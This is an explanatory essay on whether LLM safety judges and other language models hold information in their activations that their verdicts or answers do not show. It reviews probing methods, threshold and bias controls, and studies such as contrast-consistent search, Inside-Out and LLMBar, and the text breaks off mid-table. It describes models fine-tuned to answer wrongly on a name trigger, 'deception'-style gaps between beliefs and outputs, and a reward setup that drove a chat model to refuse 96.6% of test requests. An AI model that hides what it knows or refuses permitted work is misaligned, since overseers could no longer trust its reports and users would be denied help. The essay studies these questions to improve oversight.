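# Do LLM Safety Judges Know More Internally Than Their Verdicts Show?

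## What a safety judge is and how its activations are read

A safety judge is a language model that people use to decide whether a text, a request or an action is harmful. The judge receives the material along with a statement of what counts as harm, and returns a verdict, usually one word such as "safe" or "unsafe". These verdicts are often wrong. Anyone with the model's weights can record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a verdict, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the right label from them. Probes sometimes do much better than the judges' own verdicts. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) reports this result across fifty judges that had to pick the better of two answers. The internal–output gap is the difference between how well a probe predicts a label from the activations and how well the verdict matches that label.

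Such a gap could arise because the judge represented the correct answer internally but didn't output it, or for more mundane reasons. Telling these explanations apart requires some understanding of how a judge produces its verdict and how a probe produces its own.

### Uses and kinds of judge

Whether a reply is safe often depends on context, such as the country and the product in the case of a reply about alcohol. A simple program can't make such judgments, and people can't read replies fast enough to check them all. Developers therefore use language models as judges, which *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) describes as the main way to evaluate safety at scale. To score a benchmark, developers have the judge read a model's replies to harmful requests, and the share it passes becomes the model's safety score. They also use judges in deployed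 products to block requests before the model answers them or replies before the user sees them.

Judges' verdicts are also used to train other models. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how general Qwen models voted on training labels for a new safety judge, whose verdicts then served as a reward in training a chat model. When "safe" verdicts were the only reward, the chat model's refusal rate on a test set of mostly harmful requests rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The team regarded this as degenerate, since refusing is the easiest way to get a "safe" verdict. A judge's blind spots could presumably pass into a trained model in the same way.

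Most safety judges are general-purpose models instructed to judge, as were ten of the 13 that Alloula and colleagues tested. The other three were guards, which are models that developers train specifically for safety classification and use to screen another model's inputs or outputs. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and much-copied guard of the same name. Meta built it by fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and replies labelled by the company's red team. Qwen3Guard had more than 1.19 million training samples. The difference between guards and general-purpose models matters for probing because a guard's training has already pushed its activations towards separating safe from unsafe, as its training labels define them, whereas a general model's activations serve many tasks and the instruction has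 to make harmfulness prominent in them.

### From text to verdict

Llama Guard's input has four parts: a list of harm categories with guidelines, an instruction on whether to assess the user's message or the assistant's, the conversation itself, and the required output format. In the developers' example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct output is "safe" for the question and "unsafe" for the answer, with a second line naming the category, criminal planning.

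The model splits all this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result. A layer has two components. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms what is there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the stream at layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

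h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the stream after attention has made its addition. Since layers only add, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have written.

The verdict comes from the stream at the last token of the input. After the final layer, the model multiplies that vector by a matrix that yields one number, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. In Llama Guard "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the first token of output settles the matter. (A judge that writes out its reasoning first repeats the whole process for each token of reasoning, and the activations at the verdict then depend on that reasoning as well.)

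We can read a judge in three places. The verdict is the word the judge outputs. The verdict probability is the probability it assigns to that word, which is also part of the output. The activations are the values the model computes before the output, and reading them requires access to the model's internals.

Many guards report only the word, but its probability is easy to recover. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guards for Taiwanese usage, uses the probability p of the first token as the harm score when that token is "unsafe", and 1 − p when it is "safe". For judges that answer a yes-or-no question, *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) subtracts the "No" logit from the "Yes" logit. Neither score is a reliable estimate of the probability of harm. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*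 (2024) reports that many guards are highly confident that a single space is safe, and many confidently classify the word "unsafe" on its own as unsafe. However, a poorly calibrated score can still rank inputs in the right order.

### What the output already contains

Suppose a judge reads ten replies, four of them harmful, and estimates the probability that each is unsafe. It gives the harmful replies 0.92, 0.81, 0.44 and 0.37, and the harmless ones 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.02. It flags any reply above 0.5, so it flags two of the four harmful replies and none of the harmless ones.

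Eight of the ten verdicts are right, so accuracy is 80%. Recall, the share of harmful items that the judge flags, is two out of four, or 50%. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items that it flags, is zero. AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The harmful item scores higher in all 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, so AUROC is 1.

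This judge misses half of the harmful replies, but its verdict probability perfectly separates harmful replies from harmless ones. Moving the threshold to 0.35 corrects both errors without a probe. Even a probe that scored 100% on these replies would add no information beyond the verdict probability.

If only the last harmful reply's score changes, from 0.37 to 0.12, three harmless replies outrank it, AUROC falls to 21/24 = 0.875, and no threshold classifies all ten replies correctly (the best gets nine). Only in a case like this could the activations hold something that the verdict probability lacks. Comparing a probe's AUROC with a judge's accuracy therefore proves very little. The probe has to beat the verdict probability on the same measure, or beat the verdict with its threshold tuned on the same labelled examples.

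Thresholds are a source of error in published guards. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which users can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The model itself is the same in both modes. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the four-billion-parameter version has an F1 score of 68.3 in strict mode and 80.7 in loose mode. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. On another benchmark, Aegis, the same version scores 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a guard of a different design, reports both a ranking measure that averages over all thresholds and F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5, so readers can distinguish poor ranking from a badly chosen threshold.

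### How a probe works

The usual probe is logistic regression. Take the residual stream h at one layer and one token, often the last token before the verdict, and compute

p(harmful | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. This vector is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a text's activations lie along it. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for examples labeled "harmful" and low for the rest, usually with a penalty on large weights in w. The judge's own weights stay fixed.

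Testing has to use examples that the training did not. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical width for a small model, a flat boundary can split 4,097 points in general position however one labels them, so a perfect score on a few hundred training examples means nothing. Tillman and Mossing, working at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4o, had 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for categories such as harassment and violence. They trained on 80% and tested on the remaining 522, reading the stream at about three quarters of the model's depth, where probes did best. Mukherjee and Sitaram used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data takes a turn as the test set, and also trained probes on shuffled labels, which should and did score near chance. (Checks on what a probe has memorised come in for closer treatment with disguised text.)

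Tillman and Mossing's comparison is fair because they scored both the "Yes" minus "No" difference and the probes by AUROC. Asking the model was a strong baseline, but probes beat it when given enough labelled examples. Combining the model's answer with the probe's score improved little on the better of the two alone.

The probe was trained on labelled examples that the judge did not see when it answered, so the probe's advantage may consist of what it learned from them. Activations carry information about more than a text's harmfulness, including its vocabulary, length, tone and language. A probe can combine these surface features into a harm detector that the judge never computed, and this detector will pass a held-out test as long as the test examples come from the same source. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that is encoded in the activations and one that is merely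 computable from them. They recommend simple probes because a more flexible classifier can do more of the computing itself.

Labels also reflect the annotators' policy. If the annotators were lenient and the judge followed a strict instruction, a probe trained on their labels will learn to be lenient and outscore the judge. The gap will then measure a disagreement about rules. The Qwen3Guard scores above suggest how large this effect could be.

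A useful check is to train something that does not read the judge's activations on the same labels, such as a word-count classifier or another model. Tillman and Mossing report anecdotally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence. When a baseline like this matches the probe, the probe may still be a good classifier that takes little compute, but its score is weak evidence about what the larger model represents internally.

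### Decodability, causal influence and causal use

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims that discussions of hidden knowledge often conflate. Decodability means that a probe can predict the label from the activations. Causal influence means that changing the activations changes the verdict. Causal use means that the judge relied on the information to reach the verdict it gave. They present evidence for the first two in their judges and leave causal use open.

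A label can be decodable without influencing the model's output because later layers may not use the information. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) pointed out that early researchers largely assumed a model uses what a probe finds. Testing for influence requires an intervention. In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction v to the stream while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, and observes the output. The experimenter can also erase what the probe reads by subtracting the part of h that lies along w, which leaves h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w.

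Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodability is Not Causality* that a probe's weights can be a poor guide to what drives a model's output. They studied a probe for the truth of factual statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation vector into a few components from a large dictionary. They ranked the components by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing shared components flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random components, even though it changed the probe's score far more than removing the shared ones did. The experiment covered one probe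 in one mid-sized model that was instructed to answer falsely.

Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping some middle-layer activations between images changed the count, even though probes recovered little about the count from those activations.

Showing that a judge ordinarily uses information in its activations is harder than showing that those activations can influence its verdict. Barez and colleagues note that a steering vector may disturb several things at once or act through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use, so a flipped verdict shows only that changing the activations can change the verdict. If erasing the information leaves the verdict unchanged, the model may still be using a second copy stored elsewhere. Decodability on new data is enough for someone who only wants better labels, but not to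 support the claim that a judge knew a reply was harmful and called it safe anyway.

### Whose activations

The evidence on safety probes comes from studies that probe either the protected model, which answers the request, or a judge model, which assesses the exchange. *PGuard* (2026), which proposes a probe-like guard for models that handle images and text, distinguishes "native" guardrails, which use the protected model's activations, from "external" ones, which run a separate safety model over the conversation.

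Only a probe on the judge directly tests the internal–output gap, because only the judge has issued a verdict to compare with the probe's result. The activations of the model that writes a reply may also contain information that isn't in the text, such as what it is about to write next, and a judge that sees only the text has no access to that information. The same network can serve in either role. When Tillman and Mossing ran a passage through GPT-4o on its own, the model was only processing text. Appending a question about whether the passage contained violence made it a judge, and probes trained on its activations then needed fewer labelled examples to do well.

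## Factual questions: internal scores compared with stated answers

Researchers first looked for a gap between models' internal information and their outputs in factual questions, where people rarely dispute the right answer. When a language model names the wrong manufacturer of a bus, it may lack the fact, or its activations may contain information that identifies the right manufacturer. The idea that models know more than they say grew out of attempts to show that the second case occurs.

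### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) worried that a model trained to imitate human text would reproduce human misconceptions, and that a model people reward for convincing answers might make errors its raters can't detect. Such a model might still represent what is true, since truth is useful for many tasks. Because people can't provide correct labels for questions they can't answer, Burns and colleagues wanted a probe that didn't need labels.

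Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a clear question can't have both "yes" and "no" as its answer. It writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the activations for each version. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", because otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be the last word. A linear probe turns each adjusted activation into a probability that the version is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

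L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also minimise it, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 for both has a loss of 0.25.

The loss is zero when p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0, but also when p⁺ is 0 and p⁻ is 1. It therefore doesn't determine which end of the probe's direction means "true", and Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading scored higher. The formula also doesn't refer to truth, so any feature that is present in one version of a pair and absent from the other would satisfy it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method implicitly assumes that truth is the most salient feature left after the adjustment for the last word.

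Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the method's probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 62.8% for the model's most probable answer. Shifting the model's threshold so that its answers split evenly between the two options raised its accuracy to 67.2%, so a badly placed threshold accounted for more than half of the probe's lead. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

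Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on its activations stayed above 80%. A footnote in the paper reports that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so UnifiedQA may have done worse only because the added questions were unfamiliar input, not because their answers were wrong.

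### Models trained to answer wrongly

A cleaner test needs a model that gives a wrong answer even though it can be shown to produce the right one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning eight base models on each of twelve datasets. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, for instance, the models were trained to accept a sum in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

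The researchers trained probes only on Alice prompts and tested them on Bob prompts. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, and the probe recovered 75%. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that had learned Bob's answers and 0.87 for one that had learned Alice's. Middle-layer probes tracked the truth, while later-layer probes sometimes tracked the model's upcoming output. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% in the harder test, but only 15% when trained on all the prompts without labels, as its inventors intended.

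Mallen and colleagues created the gap between internal scores and stated answers by fine-tuning the models. This changed the weights only slightly. It may have left the original computation of the answer intact and added a late step that switches the answer depending on the name in the prompt, which would also explain the difference between layers. It is fairly natural to say these models know the answer, because changing that name makes the same network produce it, but an ordinary model that names the wrong manufacturer may not have computed the right one anywhere.

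### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for the gap in ordinary models, and first defined what they were looking for. They argue that one generated answer is a poor measure of knowledge, because it depends on the phrasing of the question and on how the software picks words from the model's probabilities. A model that knows where the Empire State Building is should also accept both "NYC" and "New York City". They therefore define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above plausible wrong ones. Given a question q, a set of candidate answers and some way of scoring them with the model,

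K_q = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

K is the average of this over different phrasings of the question, though the study used only one phrasing. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if K is 1 and 0 otherwise. K is close to AUROC, but Gekhman and colleagues compute it within each question, so detecting which questions are easy doesn't raise a probe's K.

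A scoring method is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities. The researchers used three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). For P(True), they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and took the probability of the option meaning "correct". P(True) therefore corresponds to a safety judge's verdict probability. The internal score came from a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer together. By the researchers' definition, a model has hidden knowledge when an internal score yields a higher average K than every possible external score, by a statistically significant margin. Nobody can test every external score, so a study can only show that a probe beats the ones tested.

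One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct gave these scores:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
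| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. P(True) fails to score the correct answer higher in three of them. It ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group" and scores both "BMW Group" and "BMW" above "Volvo". The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, which is all the study means by "perfect knowledge". But all its scores are below 0.5, so as a yes-or-no classifier it would have rejected all six answers.

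The full study covered Gemma, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, added the reference answer if it was missing, and had another model grade them all. The probe had a higher K than every external score in all twelve combinations of model and topic. In relative terms, its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, and it did particularly well in Llama, so asking Llama to judge the answers recovered most of the information the probe extracted.

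### Answers the models never produced

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the reference answer to the candidates, and in 9% of the questions the probe scored it above every wrong answer. The share was 7.2% when they counted only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the reference answers had been among the candidates.

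These cases are the most surprising in the study and the easiest to doubt. The added answers came from a database, while the competing answers came from the model. The probe's positive training examples matched the database's wording exactly, and its negative examples were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual wordings more likely. The probe may therefore have partly learned what a database entry looks like. A classifier that read only the text of the answers would show whether it did. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) lists that control among the steps missing from earlier work, including *Inside-Out*.

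Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that whether a model can produce an answer depends a good deal on how it is asked. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared three larger models with reasoning on and off, drawing up to 100 answers per question. With reasoning on, the models produced a correct answer at least once for many more questions, in some cases nearly twice as many, even though most of the questions needed no reasoning steps. Even filler text helped Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% to 26.2% when the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times.

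*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the original passage up to that point. It counts a fact as known only if the model can answer differently worded questions about it in both directions (what did this person write, and who wrote this book). GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models encoded but didn't directly know. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. They measured only outputs, so their results don't show that prompts reach the same facts as a probe. Still, P(True) measured after the model has reasoned about the answer is an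 obvious external score to add to the *Inside-Out* comparison.

### Where the signal is and how far it transfers

The *Inside-Out* probe worked on short answers to four kinds of question. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models write free-form responses on ten datasets and trained probes to predict whether each response was correct. The probes' performance depended heavily on which token they read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the signal was strongest at "Hartford". For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, a probe on the last token of the response had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.85 for a probe on the last token of the exact answer and 0.75 for the best score from output probabilities. Probing the wrong token can therefore miss information that the activations contain.

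Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other nine datasets. Most results were above 0.5, but the probes generally did little better than their best output-based score, so this is weak evidence of a general truth signal. The probes transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as one set of factual questions and another. The researchers conclude that models encode truthfulness in several skill-specific ways.

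*Circe* (2026) tested a detector trained on ready-made answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The detector performed close to chance on answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written to the same benchmark. Across four benchmarks, this detector and a second supervised one had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58. A detector that had found the model's own assessment of truth should still work when the answers come from a different source, so this one may have learned features specific to its training answers instead.

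Orgad and colleagues also used their probes to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. For some groups of questions on which the model had no preference for the correct answer, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. The text alone may explain much of this gain too. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe choosing among four finished answers picked a correct one for 34 of 39 questions. A selector based only on the answers' length and whether they were complete picked a correct one for 35. Most sets of four contained an answer with no readable result, and avoiding it was often enough to pick a correct one. The short names in *Inside-Out* make this kind of cue less likely but don't rule it out.

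### Confabulation, deception and heterogeneity

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined the disagreements between probes and outputs one by one. It found little support for comparing models to liars, a comparison some researchers had drawn from early findings of this sort.

Suppose a model is asked "Is Sting a police officer?" and wrongly answers "yes" with 95% confidence. If the probe gives "no" a probability of 55%, Liu and colleagues call the disagreement confabulation, because the output is confident while the probe is uncertain. If the probe gives "no" a probability of 95%, they call it "deception", and they put the word in quotation marks because they don't claim that the model intends anything. They use heterogeneity for cases where the probe does better on some questions and the output on others.

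Liu and colleagues tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three datasets. On BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), GPT-J's output was right 61.8% of the time and the probe 62.5%. On science exam questions, the output was right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%. Confident contradictions between the two were rare in both datasets, and on BoolQ the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK, a set of true and false statements, had many cases of "deception", but the probe also made many errors there. The models' outputs on CREAK were no more accurate than chance, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the results.

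Much of the probes' advantage came from calibration. When a probe gave an answer 70%, the answer was right about 70% of the time, while the outputs were often far too confident. A well-calibrated guess at 55% is right slightly more often than not, which over many questions is enough to beat an output that is confident for poor reasons. Averaging the probe and the output could improve on both, and it raised GPT-J's accuracy on the science questions to 90.5%. That gain is hard to explain if the probe reads the model's actual belief and the output merely misreports it.

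Villuri and colleagues made a sharper version of this argument with newer models. They asked small Qwen3 models to answer in one word whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single edit. The smallest model answered "yes" every time.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
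| Accuracy, choosing between "yes" and "no" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the "yes" minus "no" logit | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The gap between a probe with an AUROC of 0.964 and a model that always says "yes" comes mostly from the model's decision threshold. The model's own logits ranked the conclusions nearly as well as the probe did, but all of them lay on the "yes" side of the threshold. Moving the threshold brought accuracy to 81.0%. Setting it at the median score, which needs no labelled examples, had the same result, and four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect. The probe still led by 0.076, though its lead shrank to 0.008 in the largest model. This advantage is small but real, since the probe was right on 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the four-billion-parameter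 model got wrong.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. This fits studies that compare a probe with a model's stated answers. It fits *Inside-Out* less well. Gekhman and colleagues computed P(True) using only the difference between two output logits, and their probe ranked answers better than P(True) did, which a misplaced threshold can't explain.

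The wording of the question might explain some of the gap between internal and external scores. *Inside-Out* used a single prompt for P(True), in which the model chose "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, the rankings from some larger models were almost exactly reversed, with an AUROC of 0.03 in one case. The letters in *Inside-Out* can't have had that large an effect, since P(True) was its best external score, but another prompt could narrow the gap. The two studies also used different tasks, and recalling obscure facts may leave more information unexpressed in the activations than checking a short argument does.

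### Whether "knows" is the right word

Each of these supervised probes learned from labelled answers, so its scores could reflect knowledge from the labels rather than the model's own. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues removed overlaps between the training and test facts, so the probe couldn't have learned who builds the Volvo B58 from the training set. They also trained mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing the correct answer with a wrong one that it had also produced. Otherwise, they reasoned, the probe might learn to detect questions the model can't answer instead of learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. Halving the training set to about 1,000 questions hardly changed the probe's performance.

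The labels still determined how the probe weighed the information in the activations. That information may have been only loose associations, such as one between "Volvo" and other names of buses, which would give a high K even if the model had not judged the answer correct.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions and answers so that the model, like the probe, had labelled examples to learn from. The fine-tuned model's output beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on the search questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier that uses only features of the question, such as its length, subject and the year it mentions. A question about an event after the model's training ended is easy to recognise, without access to the model,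 as one the model will get wrong.

Contrast-consistent search was an attempt to avoid using labels. It did worse than supervised probes wherever researchers compared the two, and it needs outside information to determine which end of its direction means "true".

Philosophers ask for more than successful prediction. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes knowledge as belief that is true and especially well supported, and treats belief as a kind of representation that is defective when it is false. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for a belief-like representation in a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The *Inside-Out* probe is reasonably accurate, at least in how it ranks answers. Coherence requires that related statements fit together, and some probes fail on statements that contain "not".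 The transfer results of Orgad and colleagues make uniformity across subjects doubtful. The ranking experiments do not address use, since they test only whether the information can be decoded.

Calderon and colleagues use more modest terms, which probably suit this evidence better. By their definition, a model encodes a fact without knowing it if it can supply the fact in one setting but not in others. The *Inside-Out* results support a similar claim, that the activations of these three models contain information that separates right answers from wrong ones better than the output scores tested so far. The quirky models come closer to knowing, since they answer correctly when the prompt says "Alice". In ordinary models, the case for "knows" would be stronger if a better question or a little more reasoning led the model to state the answer that the probe had ranked first.

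## Choosing the better of two answers

A judge may be given a request and two replies and have to output the letter of the better reply, rather than label a single reply as safe or unsafe. Developers use these choices to rank models and to make training data, with the chosen reply as an example to imitate and the other as one to avoid. To look for an internal–output gap in this format, Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open-weight judges with between 360 million and tens of billions of parameters. They recorded the judges' verdicts and activations on eight sets of paired replies, where people had picked the better reply in each pair.

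### Position and length bias

A judge with position bias favours a reply because of its place in the order, regardless of its content. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, measured this bias by showing judges each pair of replies twice, swapping their order the second time. GPT-4 with a plain prompt chose the same reply both times for 91% of pairs, while Falcon-180B-Chat, when asked to reason first, chose consistently for only 12%.

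Order averaging uses the same two runs to cancel the bias. If the judge gives the first reply a probability of 0.70 when reply X comes first and 0.60 when reply Y does, X has probabilities of 0.70 and 0.40. These average 0.55, so the order-averaged verdict is X. The method needs a second run of the judge but no labelled examples. It also cancels a constant lean towards one verdict word, because each reply carries each letter once. Such a lean made the comparisons on factual questions hard to interpret, as with the small Qwen3 model that always answered "yes". A misplaced threshold therefore can't explain a probe's lead over the order-averaged verdict.

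Many judges also favour longer replies. Order averaging doesn't correct this length bias, since the longer reply is just as long in second place.

### A benchmark that misleads judges

Zeng and colleagues built a benchmark, LLMBar, on which such biases produce wrong verdicts. Each of its 419 items has an instruction, a reply that follows it and a reply that doesn't. In the largest group of the 319 adversarial items, the right reply is usually a weak model's attempt at the instruction. The wrong reply answers a similar but different instruction and comes from a stronger model or a person, so it is often better written. For each candidate item, the researchers collected eight choices from judges based on ChatGPT and dropped the item if most were right. They then checked the remaining items by hand. Two experts agreed on 57 of a sample of 60 adversarial items.

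Judges do so badly on the adversarial items partly because Zeng and colleagues kept the pairs that judges in 2023 got wrong. A low score on these items therefore doesn't measure how often judges err in ordinary use.

The 50 judges had a mean accuracy of 0.483 against the human labels on the adversarial items, and 0.456 after order averaging, where guessing would score 0.5. Almost three quarters of the judges scored below 0.5, although the same judges had a median accuracy of 0.89 on the easy items. Order averaging lowered accuracy because it removed position bias, which pulls accuracy towards 0.5, since a judge that always picks the first reply is right about half the time. With position bias removed, the length bias was easier to see.

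A rule that always picks the shorter reply scores 0.799. The stronger models' replies were presumably longer as well as more polished. If the ChatGPT-based judges favoured length, the filter would also have kept mostly pairs where the longer reply was worse.

### The probes and their controls

Mukherjee and Sitaram trained two kinds of probe on each judge. For the lens probe, they took the residual stream at each layer, at the token just before the verdict, and applied the judge's own final step to it, skipping the remaining layers. This gives one number per layer, a kind of early verdict. The probe learns a weight for each layer plus a constant, so it has 41 parameters in a judge with 40 layers. The second probe compresses the residual stream itself to 48 numbers and learns a weight for each. Both probes combine the two answer orders.

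On the adversarial items, the lens probe reached 0.758 and the residual-stream probe 0.846. Without a trained probe, the early verdicts were wrong at every depth, and averaging them across the layers gave 0.461. So these judges don't seem to have reached the right verdict halfway through and then changed it. The right answer appeared only when a probe had learned from human labels how to combine the numbers.

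The obvious worry is that the probe learned to pick the shorter reply. That rule alone scores 0.799, and a reply's length is easy to read from the activations. To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features of the replies, including length, position, lists, headers, code and digits. They fitted a linear regression to predict the probe's inputs from these features and trained the probe only on the remainder,

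h̃ = h − (Bs + c)

where h is the probe's input, s is the list of nine features, and B and c come from the regression. Accuracy fell to 0.610 for the lens probe and 0.686 for the residual-stream probe. With shuffled labels, the same procedures gave 0.500 and 0.507.

The residual-stream probe thus lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The regression may have removed too much, because the better reply on this benchmark is usually shorter, so real information about quality also correlates with length. It may also have removed too little, because a linear regression doesn't remove nonlinear effects of length or the effects of unmeasured features. In a second control, which used a length-balanced subset instead of regression, the probe scored 0.684 and the order-averaged verdict 0.482. I wouldn't trust either control alone, but it is reassuring that two quite different methods leave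 about the same amount of signal.

The shuffled labels show that the testing procedure doesn't produce high scores by accident, for instance by letting the probe memorise its test items. The signal could still reflect something other than quality, since a probe that had learned only to measure length would also fall to chance when its labels were shuffled.

In the largest adversarial group, a weak model usually wrote the right reply, so a probe could do well by recognising that model's style. None of the controls above rules this out. The surface features, nine counts of formatting and length, would capture the style only in part, and every other reader that Mukherjee and Sitaram compared used the judge. The text-only control that Villuri and colleagues ask for would show how much the judge's activations add.

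A strong judge also doesn't need a probe to do well on these items. In 2023, GPT-4 was right on 73.1% of them with a plain prompt. Zeng and colleagues raised this to 82.8% by adding rules, criteria GPT-4 had written for each instruction, and GPT-4's own reply for comparison. That is close to the average for probes on 50 mostly smaller judges.

### When the probes help

The table below gives the mean accuracy of the 50 judges on each of the eight sets, including LLMBar. The surface-confound score in the second column is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the replies, tested on items it wasn't trained on.

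| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict | Order-averaged verdict | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
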